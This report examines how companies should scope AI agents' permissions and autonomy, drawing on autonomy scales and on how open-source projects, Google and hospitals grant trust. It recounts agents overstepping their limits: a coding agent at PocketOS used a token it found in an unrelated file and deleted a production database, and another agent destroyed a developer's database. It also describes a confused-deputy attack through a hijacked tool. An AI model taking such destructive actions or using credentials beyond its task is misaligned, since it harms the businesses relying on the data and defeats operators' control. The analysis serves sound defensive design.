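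IMDA suggests as a rule of thumb that people should not be able to give an agent more rights than they have themselves. That rule would still let a chief technology officer give an agent all of their own rights, so the company also has to apply least privilege, which limits the agent to those of its user's rights that the task requires. An agent repairing a test database, for example, gets access to that database but not to the live one, even if its user can change both.

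Giving the agent its own identity doesn't solve the problem if that identity has broad rights. An employee who can't approve payments could ask an agent that can. Security specialists call such an agent a confused deputy because it uses its authority for someone who lacks it. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a purchasing agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, then uses the agent's rights to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because they show a trusted agent doing its job. To prevent this, the company has to check, for each request, both whether the agent may take the action and whether the person asking may.

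### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor's coding agent with Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing.

Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a mismatched credential and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume. A volume is a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. The agent looked for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for everything else in the account. The agent sent one request, and nine seconds later the production database was gone. Aquino reports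 that the volume had the same name in staging and in production.

The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental businesses that used PocketOS had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the businesses rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

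Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway's chief executive contacted Crane that weekend and that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes. Crane had believed that the newer backups were deleted with the volume, because Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups. According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway said that the deletion made the backups look unavailable and that it also keeps disaster backups at another site.

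Crane also complains that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including a single-project token that customers can restrict to one environment, and that PocketOS's token was the broadest kind. He concedes that the process for creating a token "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". But none of the tokens he lists is limited to one type of action, such as changing domains. Finer permissions were available only through a separate login system for outside apps. So Crane seems to be wrong about environments and right about operations.

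When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken the rules it was given. This confession, as he calls it, is weak evidence of what went wrong, because the model wrote it afterwards in answer to a pointed question. One of the rules it quoted prohibited destructive "git commands", which are commands to the program that tracks versions of code. That rule didn't literally cover the deletion, which was a request to Railway.

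### Which rule would have stopped it

| Control | Likely effect on the deletion |
|---|---|
| A written level, such as "routine staging tasks, ask when stuck" | None, because the token would still have worked |
| No production credentials in any file the agent can read | Prevents it |
| A token that can only change domains | Prevents it |
| A token for a single environment | Prevents it if that environment is staging, but the domains may have belonged to the live service |
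| A token that expires soon after the domain change | Prevents it, unless the agent finds the token in time |
| Approval by a person, through a channel the agent can't use | Prevents it if the person reads the request carefully |
| A 48-hour delay before a deletion becomes final | Doesn't prevent it, but lets PocketOS undo it |

Least privilege is the clearest answer. PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains. Railway apparently offered no such token, but PocketOS could have kept the broad token out of the agent's reach, inside a small program that only changed domains.

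A written level would have made no difference, because the agent was already working on a routine task in a test environment, which almost any ladder would give a beginner. Railway's system had no information about the agent's level. It checked the token and carried out the request, as it would have for an engineer or an automated script. A better agent might have stopped to ask, but Crane was paying for a flagship model and had given it explicit safety rules.

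Railway has since extended its 48-hour delay to cover deletions made through the API. It also recommends that agents connect through a service that issues short-lived tokens for the projects a user selects. Abdelwahab overstates the protection in saying that the service's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. PocketOS's agent used a token it found on disk, and another agent could do the same even if its owner had set up the safer connection.

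The problem also occurs outside Railway. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that in July an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed a developer's database. The backups saved only part of the data.

### Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix

A company with many agents needs a record of what it has allowed each one to do. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) proposes a table for this. Zeltser designed it for security teams but says it would work for any department. Each row covers one workflow in which an agent's mistakes would be costly or hard to reverse, and records five decisions about it.

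Here is an invented row for an agent with a job like the one at PocketOS:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Workflow | Repairing the staging environment |
| Autonomy | Reads logs and changes settings alone; may only propose deletions |
| Accountable person | The head of infrastructure |
| Gate | The head of infrastructure approves each deletion |
| Residual risk | A wrong setting could stop testing for a day; a nightly copy limits the loss |
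| Reevaluation trigger | A new model or any attempted deletion; the row expires on 31 March 2027 |

The autonomy column allows a different level for each kind of action, so the agent can read freely but still need permission to delete. Zeltser distinguishes authority, which is what an agent may do, from autonomy, which is how independently it may do it. The arrangement has an expiry date, so it lapses unless somebody renews it, which is how security teams already treat exceptions to their policies.

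This improves on assigning each agent a single level, but many companies have nothing like it. Zeltser cites a survey by the training organization SANS in which 41% of organizations used generative AI for security work under a strict policy and 39% used it informally with no policy.

Filling in a row of the matrix doesn't restrict the agent by itself. Zeltser says that every row needs enforcement, through the tools' permission settings or a manual check. If PocketOS had filled in the row above, the domain token would still have been in its file and would still have worked. The matrix has no column for credentials, and one would be worth adding. The company should fill it in by searching the agent's machine for tokens and testing what they can do, because Crane was wrong about what his own token could do. The credentials should also expire on the same date as the row, so that the agent loses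 access when its permission ends.

### What official guidance recommends

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organizations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They recommend increasing access and autonomy in phases and reducing both after failures. This resembles a career ladder with demotions, although they don't specify how many successes should earn an increase. They also want people to decide which actions need approval, and would prohibit agents from changing their own privileges.

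One proposal would apply a version of the two-person rule to actions with moderate stakes, requiring several agents to approve them. High-stakes actions would also need a human's approval. Approval by agents alone has the same weakness as letting a model review work by a copy of itself.

IMDA is less restrictive and gives examples of companies that let agents act alone. Dayos, which sells business automation, sorted its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent does not act on the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and changes to permissions. Dayos reports that it saves $121,000 a year in licences but gives no error rate.

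The drug company MSD has five levels of agency for its AI agents, and it is building software to enforce its policies before it allows the higher levels. This is the right order because a company that allows the higher levels first has to rely on its agents to follow the policies until the software is ready.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked whether an agent should have a fixed identity or one that lasts for a single task, and how organizations should issue, update and revoke its keys. According to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing, the paper drew more than 600 formal responses and NIST is planning a demonstration project. In September, NIST (2026) finished guidelines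 on protecting access tokens from misuse. Companies setting up agents now can't wait for a settled standard, but they can already apply least privilege and put expiry dates on access, practices security teams know from managing human staff.

### The cost of tight access

Tight access blocks legitimate work, and Claude Code already stops fairly often to ask for missing credentials or access. Suppose a company has 20 agents that each do 50 tasks a day, and 5% of the tasks need a permission the agent lacks. Handling the resulting 50 requests at four minutes each takes more than three hours of somebody's time a day. If the average wait is 45 minutes, the agents wait a total of 37.5 hours a day.

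Someone will eventually suggest giving the agents broad access so that work isn't held up. In the agencies' story about the purchasing agent, the company does this "to reduce friction". At PocketOS, an agent had power over the production database, apparently without anyone deciding to grant it, because the easiest way to create a token produced one with full permissions.

Sending every request to a person may not be safe either. Someone who handles 50 access requests a day could easily become as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's experiment with the dangerous command.

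A company can reduce requests by granting low-risk access automatically for a short time and reserving human review for deletions, payments and changes to permissions. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's case studies, reads files without asking. A user's approval for editing files lasts one session, while an approval for a command can be permanent. Permanent approvals save time, but they pile up, and after a year the user may not remember what they allowed. CodeBuddy partly deals with this by asking again when a command looks suspicious, even if the user approved a similar one earlier.

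Revoking access doesn't recover data that someone has already copied, so requests to read salary records shouldn't be in the same risk tier as requests to read a public calendar. Dayos, however, puts access requests in its lowest tier, with password resets, because it considers them fully reversible.

An agent can sometimes do its work without access to sensitive information. On Railway, administrators can restrict an environment so that other members can still release code to it but can't see its settings or logs. An agent with those rights could release a finished change through the normal process without seeing the production passwords.

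The company should also keep adding and removing permissions. It can make a harmless permission part of an agent's role if the agent has asked for it 40 times in a month and received it every time, and it can remove a permission the agent hasn't used for three months. People will push for additions because missing permissions hold up their work, but hardly anyone complains about an agent having a permission it doesn't use. Somebody therefore has to schedule the removals, or the agent will end up with broad access that nobody decided to give it.

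## How job levels compare with existing scales of agent autonomy

Researchers, vendors and engineers have written autonomy scales, which are ordered levels describing how independently an AI system acts. A company that wants levels for its agents could start from one of these scales instead of a career ladder.

Numbered scales of autonomy are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment. The best-known version is SAE J3016, which sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver keeps watching the road. Reavis (2026), in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, credits the standard with giving regulators, carmakers and insurers a shared vocabulary, and proposes a similar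 one for agents.

No such vocabulary exists for agents yet, partly because the scales put different things in order.

### What each scale orders

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, order the roles a user can take. They illustrate all five levels with the same agent and the same request, for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy:

- **L1, operator:** the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarizes a page on request.
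- **L2, collaborator:** the user and the agent divide the work, and the user can take over any part of it.
- **L3, consultant:** the agent plans and does the work but asks for the user's preferences. The user can request changes but may be unable to take over.
- **L4, approver:** the agent contacts the user only when it needs something, such as a password, or a sign-off.
- **L5, observer:** the agent produces the report alone. The user can read its logs and switch it off.

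Neighbouring levels can differ only slightly. An L3 agent might ask the user what format a report should take, while an L4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) applied these levels to 30 agents, using public documents and developers' comments instead of tests. Many products didn't fit a single level, so the levels describe how a product is used more than the product itself. ChatGPT Agent ranged from L2 to L4, depending on the request. Some platforms for building business agents were at L1 or L2 while someone designed an agent, and at L3 to L5 once that agent was running.

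*Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) sorts ways of working with coding agents into levels of autonomy. At Level 0, the agent makes suggestions. At Level 1, it acts but asks before doing anything consequential. At Level 2, it takes on a bounded task, and at Level 3, it works towards a measurable goal. At Level 4, several agents work in parallel, and at Level 5, a manager agent hands out work and calls in a person only for exceptions.

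Osmani criticizes an earlier ladder by the programmer Steve Yegge for mixing how much one agent may do alone with how many agents a person can coordinate. But Osmani's own six levels also mix the two, since moving from Level 3 to Level 4 adds agents without necessarily giving any of them more freedom.

*The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) proposes a "trust gradient", a scale of permission to act. At "shadow", the agent drafts an action but never carries it out. At "assist", a person approves each draft. At "autonomous-sampled", the agent acts and a person checks a sample, and at "full", it acts freely, with an audit afterwards. The company sets the level separately for each skill, so a sales agent could have full autonomy to assess potential customers but remain at shadow for negotiating contracts.

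This scale comes closest to something software can enforce. A program outside the AI model checks the skill's level before allowing an action. Only a person can raise the level, though a program may lower it after a severe failure. Larsen and Moghaddam offer the design as a position to test and report no results from using it. They also concede that it controls actions but not reading, so an agent at the shadow level for every skill might still be able to read everyone's salary.

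Reavis defines levels by what a person must approve: each action at Level 1, a plan at Level 2, and at Level 3 only cases outside set limits, such as expenses over $1,000. Yoon's *How much can you delegate to agents?* (2026), written for the developer-tools company PostHog, sorts tasks instead of agents.

The same number can therefore mean quite different things:

| Scale | What it orders | Level 3 |
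|---|---|---|
| SAE J3016 | How much of the driving the car does | The car drives, and a person must be ready to take over |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | The agent leads and consults the user |
| Osmani | Ways of working with coding agents | One agent works until it reaches a measurable goal |
| Reavis | What a person approves | The agent acts within limits and escalates outside them |
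| Yoon | Tasks, by how easily people can check and undo them | The agent works unsupervised, at the top of the scale |

A vendor and a customer who agree on "a Level 3 agent" should check that they are using the same scale.

### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. An agent with excellent test scores still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. Career ladders separate the two less cleanly, because employers usually give engineers more independence once they seem able to handle it.

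Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates to make the choice of autonomy level visible to others. A developer gives an outside body a working copy of the agent and evidence that it stays at or below a certain level. The body runs its own tests and issues a certificate stating the highest level at which the agent may operate with a specific model, set of tools and environment. If the developer adds a tool that can change a database, the certificate has to be renewed.

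They also suggest determining an agent's level by testing what kind of help it needs. Testers first run the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches the required success rate, it is L5. If not, a user gives approvals, then advice, and so on until it passes.

This test partly measures capability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from autonomy. An agent that never consults anyone and often deletes the wrong files would fail the first round, but it might pass once a user gave it advice, and could then be rated L3. It would still delete files without asking when no user stepped in. A certificate should depend on whether the agent stops when it is supposed to, including on tasks it could have finished alone.

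### From job levels to autonomy levels

The table below describes five job levels in the terms of the autonomy scales. It uses the SFIA Foundation's levels because they describe both review and escalation. L marks cells based on the ladder, S cells based on an autonomy scale, and N cells that neither covers. The review entries for levels 4 and 5 come from the trust gradient. The matches in the last column are a matter of judgement, because the SFIA Foundation and Feng et al. wrote their levels for different purposes.

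| Job level | Scope | Ambiguity | Review | Access | Nearest user role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Follow | L: own routine tasks | L: seeks guidance in unexpected situations | L: close | N | S: operator |
| 2, Assist | L: a range of activities | L: decides when to seek guidance | L: regular | N | S: collaborator |
| 3, Apply | L: own assignments, some complex | L: decides when to escalate an issue | L: at agreed milestones | N | S: consultant |
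| 4, Enable | L: projects and team objectives | L: escalates when scope is affected | S: sampled checks, with approval for sensitive actions | N | S: approver |
| 5, Ensure, advise | L: significant outcomes, within a budget | L: starts own work and raises issues when objectives are at risk | S: later audit, with approval for sensitive actions | N | S: approver |

The access column is empty. Access depends on the task rather than on seniority, so a company has to fill in the column for each task class.

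In the ambiguity column, a level 1 worker should ask about anything unexpected, but from level 2 the worker decides when to ask. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) puts a similar change at Level 3 of its scale, where the agent starts deciding when to return control to a person. Agents often fail to ask when they should, so a company may want software to keep enforcing some stopping points even after agents can make that decision.

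No job level matches the observer role, which would be like having a manager who can read an engineer's files and fire the engineer, but never talk to them. Even at SFIA's level 6, people escalate when their decisions affect the organization's broader strategy. Dropbox's *IC5 Staff Reliability Engineer* describes someone who defines "both the what and how" of the work, but also considers the priorities of the wider engineering organization.

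### Unsupervised work on trivial tasks

Suppose an agent fixes the spacing and indentation in a company's code every night, and software rejects any edit that would change what the code does. Nobody approves the agent's changes or gives it instructions, so it is L5 on Feng and colleagues' scale. Its work is level 1 on SFIA's ladder because it performs routine activities in a structured environment.

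Feng and colleagues give a similar example, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision. They say it has high autonomy but low agency, by which they mean little capacity to act on its surroundings.

Either label could mislead a manager. A manager who takes "L5" to mean the company's most senior agent may give it harder work that it has never done. If "level 1" brings close review, people will waste time checking harmless changes. Reviewing 300 spacing fixes a night would take five hours at one minute each.

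An agent can do work that would count as senior on an engineering career ladder and still have low autonomy. For example, it might move a bank's records to a new system but need approval for every step.

Osmani warns against treating autonomy as status, with people taking a high level as proof of capability and checking agents too little. A ladder could make this worse because job levels are status. People are used to seeing promotion as an achievement, so they may see one even in the formatting agent, which has only been allowed to work alone.

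### Should an agent earn autonomy, or should the task decide?

*Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) argues that trust comes from "consistent, observable, and reliable performance", and that a person should approve and document every increase in autonomy. SFIA similarly advises moving an AI system to a higher level as it proves reliable.

Yoon disagrees, writing that the answer has "nothing to do with the model". For Yoon, the limit depends on two features of the task, whether people or tests can easily check the work and whether a mistake is easy to undo.

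| | Cheap to undo | Costly to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Level 3: the agent works unsupervised, as with small library upgrades | Level 2: the agent does the work, with a safety check before it takes effect |
| Hard to check | Level 1: a person reviews and merges the work, as with making code more readable | Level 0: the agent only assists |

PostHog's Level 2 example is its SQL parser, the code that interprets database queries. An engineer rewrote it with an agent and barely read the new code, because a program could check the results. But every query at PostHog goes through the parser, so a mistake could have affected the whole product. The company first ran the new parser in shadow mode, which normally means alongside the old one without using its answers, and then switched over in stages. (The agent wasn't at "shadow" in Larsen and Moghaddam's sense, since it did the work.)

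Here is how the two approaches would treat library upgrades and the parser:

| | Upgrading libraries | Replacing the SQL parser |
|---|---|---|
| Earned autonomy, new agent | Drafts only | Drafts only |
| Earned autonomy, long good record on the task | Works alone | Hardly ever applies, since a company seldom replaces its parser |
| Task rule, any agent | Works alone from the first day | Works alone until the safety checks |

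Earned autonomy works badly for the parser. An agent can build up a record on library upgrades within weeks, but not on parser work, which the company does once in ten years. The company could rely on the agent's record on other tasks, but an agent that is good at one task may be bad at another. Even an excellent record wouldn't make a faulty parser cheaper to replace.

Yoon's task rule works badly for library upgrades if agents differ in reliability, because it gives them all Level 3. Suppose two agents each do 100 upgrades a day, and undoing a bad one takes ten minutes. The company would spend ten minutes a day on repairs for an agent that gets 1% wrong, and five hours a day for one that gets 30% wrong.

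Yoon's own advice also depends partly on the model. Yoon recommends using AI to check work that now needs human judgement, and expects this to become possible for more tasks as models improve. A better model can therefore move a task from "hard to check" to "easy to check".

Yoon counts readability changes as "cheap to undo" because they stay in draft until a person merges them. By that reasoning, so was the new parser until PostHog started using it. A company should ask how much harm a mistake would do after the change takes effect. Otherwise, the human check makes the task look safe, and the company may take that as a reason to remove the check.

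Some evidence suggests that people think about autonomy task by task. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of 20 students using a general-purpose agent, participants gave it wide freedom to find files and compare information, but nearly all wanted to confirm an email before it was sent. What users prefer isn't necessarily safe, since a student might happily let an agent search files that contain passwords.

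The two approaches fit together if the task sets a ceiling and the agent's record decides how close to the ceiling it may work. In other words,

*permitted autonomy* = the lower of *what the task allows* and *what the agent has earned*

A new agent would then start by drafting library upgrades for review, and work alone once its record was good enough. For the parser, it would have to go through the safety checks however good its record was. The company could raise that limit only by changing the conditions of the work, for example by adding a way to switch back to the old parser instantly.

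In Larsen and Moghaddam's design, refunds above a threshold, hiring decisions and legal commitments need approval however much trust the agent has elsewhere. Training material from Apache Magpie gives four reasons to keep a person involved. One is about the task (the action is hard to undo), and another is about the agent's record (the skill is new and lacks adequate evaluations). Osmani recommends classifying work by risk and reversibility first, then raising autonomy as evidence accumulates.

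Whether a new agent should have to prove itself on easy, reversible work is still disputed. Starting at a low level seems worthwhile for common tasks. If the company wants to see 30 upgrades first and each takes five minutes to review, the reviews would take two and a half hours and expose an agent that gets 30% of upgrades wrong. For a harmless task that comes up twice a year, Yoon's rule makes more sense.

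Yoon calls the top level "self-driving mode", but PostHog's product of that name gives agents less control over customers' code than the name suggests. According to PostHog's *Self-driving FAQ*, the agents can't merge anything, and a person reviews every pull request. That makes the user an approver rather than an observer on Feng and colleagues' scale.

### One scale or eight

Porter, Calinescu and colleagues (2025), in *INSYTE*, object to rating autonomy on a single scale. A Level 3 car needs a person ready to take control, but a Level 3 ship on one maritime scale doesn't. Carmakers have invented "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" because the official levels don't describe their products well enough. A low rating can also lead people to overlook the risk from an unpredictable system or environment.

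Their framework rates a system from 0 to 5 on eight characteristics:

- how loosely its makers specified what it should do
- how well it adapts to change
- the range of its tasks
- the complexity of its tasks
- the variety of its environment
- how fast and how much that environment changes
- its independence from human intervention
- its independence from human monitoring

The result is a shape on an eight-sided chart. With six levels on each axis, there are about 1.7 million (6⁸) possible shapes, compared with six possible ratings on a scale like Osmani's.

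The formatting agent would get 0 for the range and complexity of its tasks and 5 for independence from intervention. The agent moving the bank's records might get 5 for complexity and 1 for independence from intervention. Their charts would make it clear that the agents are different and that neither is simply more senior.

But single scales have long helped people discuss how to divide work between humans and machines, as Porter and colleagues acknowledge. A single number also makes rules easy to write. Reavis suggests that a business owner could authorize a Level 1 system, while Level 4 would need an executive to accept the risk in writing. It would be hard to write such a rule for 1.7 million combinations.

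Sixteen researchers and practitioners tried the eight-part framework, and 15 thought it could be useful in their work. Some found it hard to choose between neighbouring levels, and one thought it needed a team of experts from several fields. The evaluation covered ease of use and usefulness but didn't test whether two teams would rate the same system the same way. A company would need to know that before basing permissions on the ratings.

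Porter and colleagues also suggest that regulators or insurers could turn the eight ratings into one risk score. That would bring back the problem with federal job grades, where a high score on one factor can hide a low score on another.

The eight characteristics don't cover which credentials a system holds or whether anyone can undo its actions, and both matter a great deal for permissions. PocketOS could have rated its agent on all eight without finding the token the agent used to delete the company's database.

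How many ratings a company needs depends on how it will use them. If it is setting permissions, it can leave out any that wouldn't change what the agent may do. For example, it can skip rating how fast the environment changes for the agent that fixes indentation, but that rating matters for an agent that trades shares, because prices may move before a person can approve an order.

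## How organizations put newcomers on trial and come to trust them

A company that wants AI agents to earn autonomy has to decide how they can earn it. Some organizations have had to decide this for people, because they give real power to near-strangers. Open-source projects let volunteers they have never met decide what goes into widely used software, and hospitals let trainee doctors treat patients. Unlike most career ladders, these organizations' rules specify what record a person needs to earn each right.

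### Review rights in Kubernetes

Kubernetes is open-source software for running programs across many servers. Anyone can propose a change to it, but only people in certain roles can help decide whether the change goes in. Kubernetes' *Community membership* lists what each role requires:

| Role | Record | Backing | New right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member | Several contributions | Two reviewers from different companies who have worked closely with the person | Automated tests run on the member's changes without anyone's permission |
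| Reviewer | 3 months as a member; main reviewer of 5 pull requests; 20 substantial ones reviewed or merged | An approver, with no objection from the other approvers | Official reviewer for one part of the code |
| Approver | 3 months as a reviewer; main reviewer of 10 substantial pull requests; 30 reviewed or merged | An owner of that part of the project, with no objection from the other owners | Can accept changes to one part of the code |

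Getting from member to approver takes at least six months. Meeting the counts only makes someone eligible. A person who knows the work still has to back the promotion, and an objection can stop it.

Each part of the Kubernetes code has a software-readable file listing its reviewers and approvers, and a promotion is a pull request that adds a name to that file. *Participating in SIG Docs*, which covers the project's documentation, explains how a program uses these files to merge a change once it has a "looks good" mark and an approver's mark, all tests pass and nobody has put it on hold.

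The rights also stay within one area, so these projects in effect already grade people by task class. Someone who reviews code elsewhere in Kubernetes has to apply separately to review documentation. The *Contributor Ladder* of Gateway API, a networking subproject, lets people become approvers for the documentation or for one set of tests.

None of the requirements covers mistakes, though. A contributor who broke something with five of 30 pull requests meets the count just as one who broke nothing does, and the project relies on the sponsor to know the difference. A company that copied only the counts would promote the agents that did the most work, regardless of how often they broke things.

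### Borrowed thresholds and idle accounts

Other projects have similar rules with different numbers. Kubeflow's *Community Membership*, openEuler's *Community Member* and the rules of Kmesh each describe a role close to that of a Kubernetes reviewer:

| Project | Minimum time | Reviews as main reviewer | Pull requests reviewed or merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes | 3 months | 5 | 20 |
| Kubeflow | 3 months | 5 | 15 |
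| openEuler | 3 months | 6 | 30 |
| Kmesh | 1 month | 5 | 10 |

Kubeflow credits Kubernetes for the design but gives no reason for asking for 15 pull requests instead of 20. The thresholds look like conventions that seemed about right to the people who wrote them. They may work well, but a company that adopts "20 pull requests" for its agents shouldn't assume that anyone has tested the number.

Kubernetes also takes rights away. Killen (2020), in *[ANNOUNCE] Kubernetes GitHub Org Clean up*, announced that the project would remove members with no recorded activity for 18 months. That applied to 146 of 1,335 members, and a third of those were owners. Its stated reasons were that membership carries extra permissions and that inactive owners can disrupt the review process. Three years later, Saggu (2023), in *[Notice] Updates to Kubernetes Org Membership Requirements*, shortened the period to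 12 months and reported that more than 600 members had contributed nothing in the past year. Even with a removal rule, the project had hundreds of unused accounts with extra rights.

An inactivity rule removes idle people but not careless ones. At Gardener, another open-source project, approvers periodically check the lists and adjust the status of anyone who is inactive or doesn't fulfil the role's responsibilities. That still depends on approvers being willing to demote someone they know, which may be easier when the colleague is an agent.

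### How Kubernetes puts AI tools on trial

Kubernetes' *AI Code Review Tools* sets out a separate trial for AI tools that review code. Someone responsible for part of the project has to request the tool, name the repositories it would work in and list the permissions it needs. The administrators check what data the tool collects and where that data goes. If they approve the tool, they switch it on in those repositories for 90 days. The team that requested it then reports on the quality of its reviews, with examples, and the administrators decide whether to expand, change or remove it.

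Like a human newcomer, the tool has a sponsor and works in a limited area. But a person must wait at least three months before promotion, while the tool's 90 days end with a decision about whether it stays. The trial has no required number of reviews and no maximum share of useless comments, so two teams could reach different conclusions from equally good trials.

No tool had completed the process when Kubernetes wrote the policy. InfoQ (2026) reports that Kubernetes has since deployed one reviewer, CodeRabbit, to several projects as a "quality gate", although a human maintainer still does the final review. In an earlier experiment with GitHub Copilot, only maintainers could request reviews because other contributors lacked licences, according to Kubernetes' *Open source maintainership in the age of AI* (2026).

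Kubernetes' *[ANNOUNCEMENT] Updates to the AI usage policy* requires contributors to disclose their use of AI but bars them from listing it as a co-author, so AI systems that write code can't build up a record of their own. If an agent writes 20 good pull requests, the person who submitted them gets the credit and moves closer to becoming a reviewer. The policy partly guards against this by requiring contributors to explain each change and to answer reviewers without AI's help. Someone who can do both has probably learned something about the code. But the number of pull requests is now weaker evidence of what a contributor knows than it was when people had to write every change themselves.

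### Google's readability certification

Every code change at Google needs three approvals: one from another engineer for correctness, one from an owner of the code, and one from someone certified in the programming language. According to Google, a technical lead who is both an owner and certified needs only the correctness approval from someone else. An intern can submit the same change but needs all three approvals from others.

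Google calls the certification "readability". To earn it, engineers send their ordinary changes to a company-wide group of reviewers, who comment on style, structure, use of shared libraries and tests. Google's *Knowledge Sharing* describes no fixed number of changes. Engineers get fewer comments over time and graduate once their code consistently meets the standard. They can then give the language approval for their own code and other people's. A former mentor estimates in Modern Descartes' *Readability* that a third to a half of Google's engineers have readability in their main language. The mentor also says that Google assigns mentors at random from a pool. Random assignment stops a candidate from picking a lenient friend.

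About 20% of Google's engineers are taking part in this system at any time, as authors or reviewers, and some consider it pointless bureaucracy. The teams responsible for C++ and Java asked Google's researchers whether it was worth the time, and promised to abolish it if it wasn't. Jaspan's *Measuring Engineering Productivity* describes how the researchers combined a survey of new graduates of the process, a quarterly survey of engineers and logs from Google's tools. Changes by certified authors got through review faster, even after the researchers controlled for tenure and for the smaller number of reviewers these authors need. Most graduates found the process worthwhile.

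The study doesn't show that certification prevents faults. The researchers decided they had no good measure of code quality, so they asked engineers to rate their own code. They surveyed only people who had finished the process, which left out anyone who gave up. Faster review could also mean that reviewers check less carefully when they see that an author is certified, which would be worrying if the author were an agent.

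### Shadowing before on-call duty

An on-call engineer gets the alert when a live service fails and has to fix it, sometimes alone at night. Google's *Accelerating SREs to On-Call and Beyond* describes how the company's site reliability engineers prepare for this.

Newcomers work through a checklist for each part of the system. Before moving on from one component, for example, they must know how to undo a release and which other services the component can't work without. A mentor checks their answers. On the team for Google Search, newcomers earn deeper access, called "powerups", by finishing sections. At first they can only read the system's state, and later they can change it.

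Next, the newcomer shadows a colleague, getting copies of real alerts, at first only in working hours, and watching the colleague deal with them. Some teams then reverse the roles, so that the newcomer takes charge of every alert while an experienced engineer diagnoses the problem separately, without changing anything, and is ready to help. Some teams finish with an exam, while others accept the completed checklist.

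The reversed arrangement suits agents well because it produces two independent answers to the same problem. If the agent restarts a server and the engineer would have undone the latest release, the company learns something whether or not the restart worked. However, with 40 alerts a week and 15 minutes for each separate diagnosis, the engineer spends ten hours a week on work that produces only evidence.

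Google recommends training practices that its teams find effective. *On-Call* describes a new team that drew up a checklist of two dozen areas to practise, and then cut machine costs by 40% while keeping its services reliable. It is unclear how much the checklist contributed, because the team also had mentors and starter projects, and there was no similar team without the training to compare it with.

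### Trial runs for Wikipedia's bots

Wikipedia has put software on trial for many years. Its bots are programs that make repetitive edits, such as correcting common misspellings. Wikipedia's bot policy requires each bot to have its own account and approval from a group of editors, the Bot Approvals Group. An operator applies by describing the task, and the group usually allows a short trial, often of a few dozen edits, before it decides. According to Wikipedia's glossary of bot terms, a bureaucrat (an editor with extra technical rights) then marks the account as a bot, usually following the group's advice.

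The mark lets other editors hide the bot's edits from their lists of recent changes. A bot that passes its trial makes many more edits, and fewer people look at each one. That is reasonable if the trial covered the kinds of pages where the bot is likely to make mistakes. A spelling bot could edit 50 ordinary articles correctly and then wrongly change the original spelling in quotations from Chaucer.

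The trial works better for a simple bot than it would for an AI agent. The bot follows the same written rules before and after approval, and a programmer can read them. An agent's behaviour depends on a model that nobody can read the way a programmer reads rules, and that the vendor may replace. But Wikipedia's practice of approving a task, rather than the bot's operator or everything the bot might do, would work for both.

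### Entrusting doctors with tasks

Medical training has the most detailed supervision levels. Olle ten Cate, a Dutch researcher of medical education, proposed in *Entrustability of Professional Activities and Competency-Based Training* (2005) that teachers should decide which tasks they trust a trainee to do, instead of only grading general skills. The scale that grew out of this idea has five levels, and a trainee can be at different levels for different tasks:

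| Level | What the trainee may do | A rough equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch | Read alerts and records |
| 2 | Act with a supervisor in the room | Act while a person watches each step |
| 3 | Act with a supervisor available quickly | Act alone, with a person on call |
| 4 | Act unsupervised | Act alone, with later audits |
| 5 | Supervise others | Approve other agents' work |

A supervisor may trust a trainee to do one procedure on a particular afternoon, based on what the supervisor has seen of the trainee and how sick the patient is. A committee usually decides on lasting promotions after considering observations from several supervisors.

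*Point-of-Care Assessment of Medical Trainee Competence for Independent Clinical Work* (Kennedy et al., 2008) used observations and interviews to identify four things clinical teachers considered when judging whether a trainee could work independently: knowledge and skill, awareness of one's own limits, truthfulness, and conscientiousness. A trainee who falsely reports checking a blood test is dangerous however skilled they are. The number of merged pull requests measures only the first of these, so an agent's trial should also record whether it asked for help when it should have and whether its reports matched its logs.

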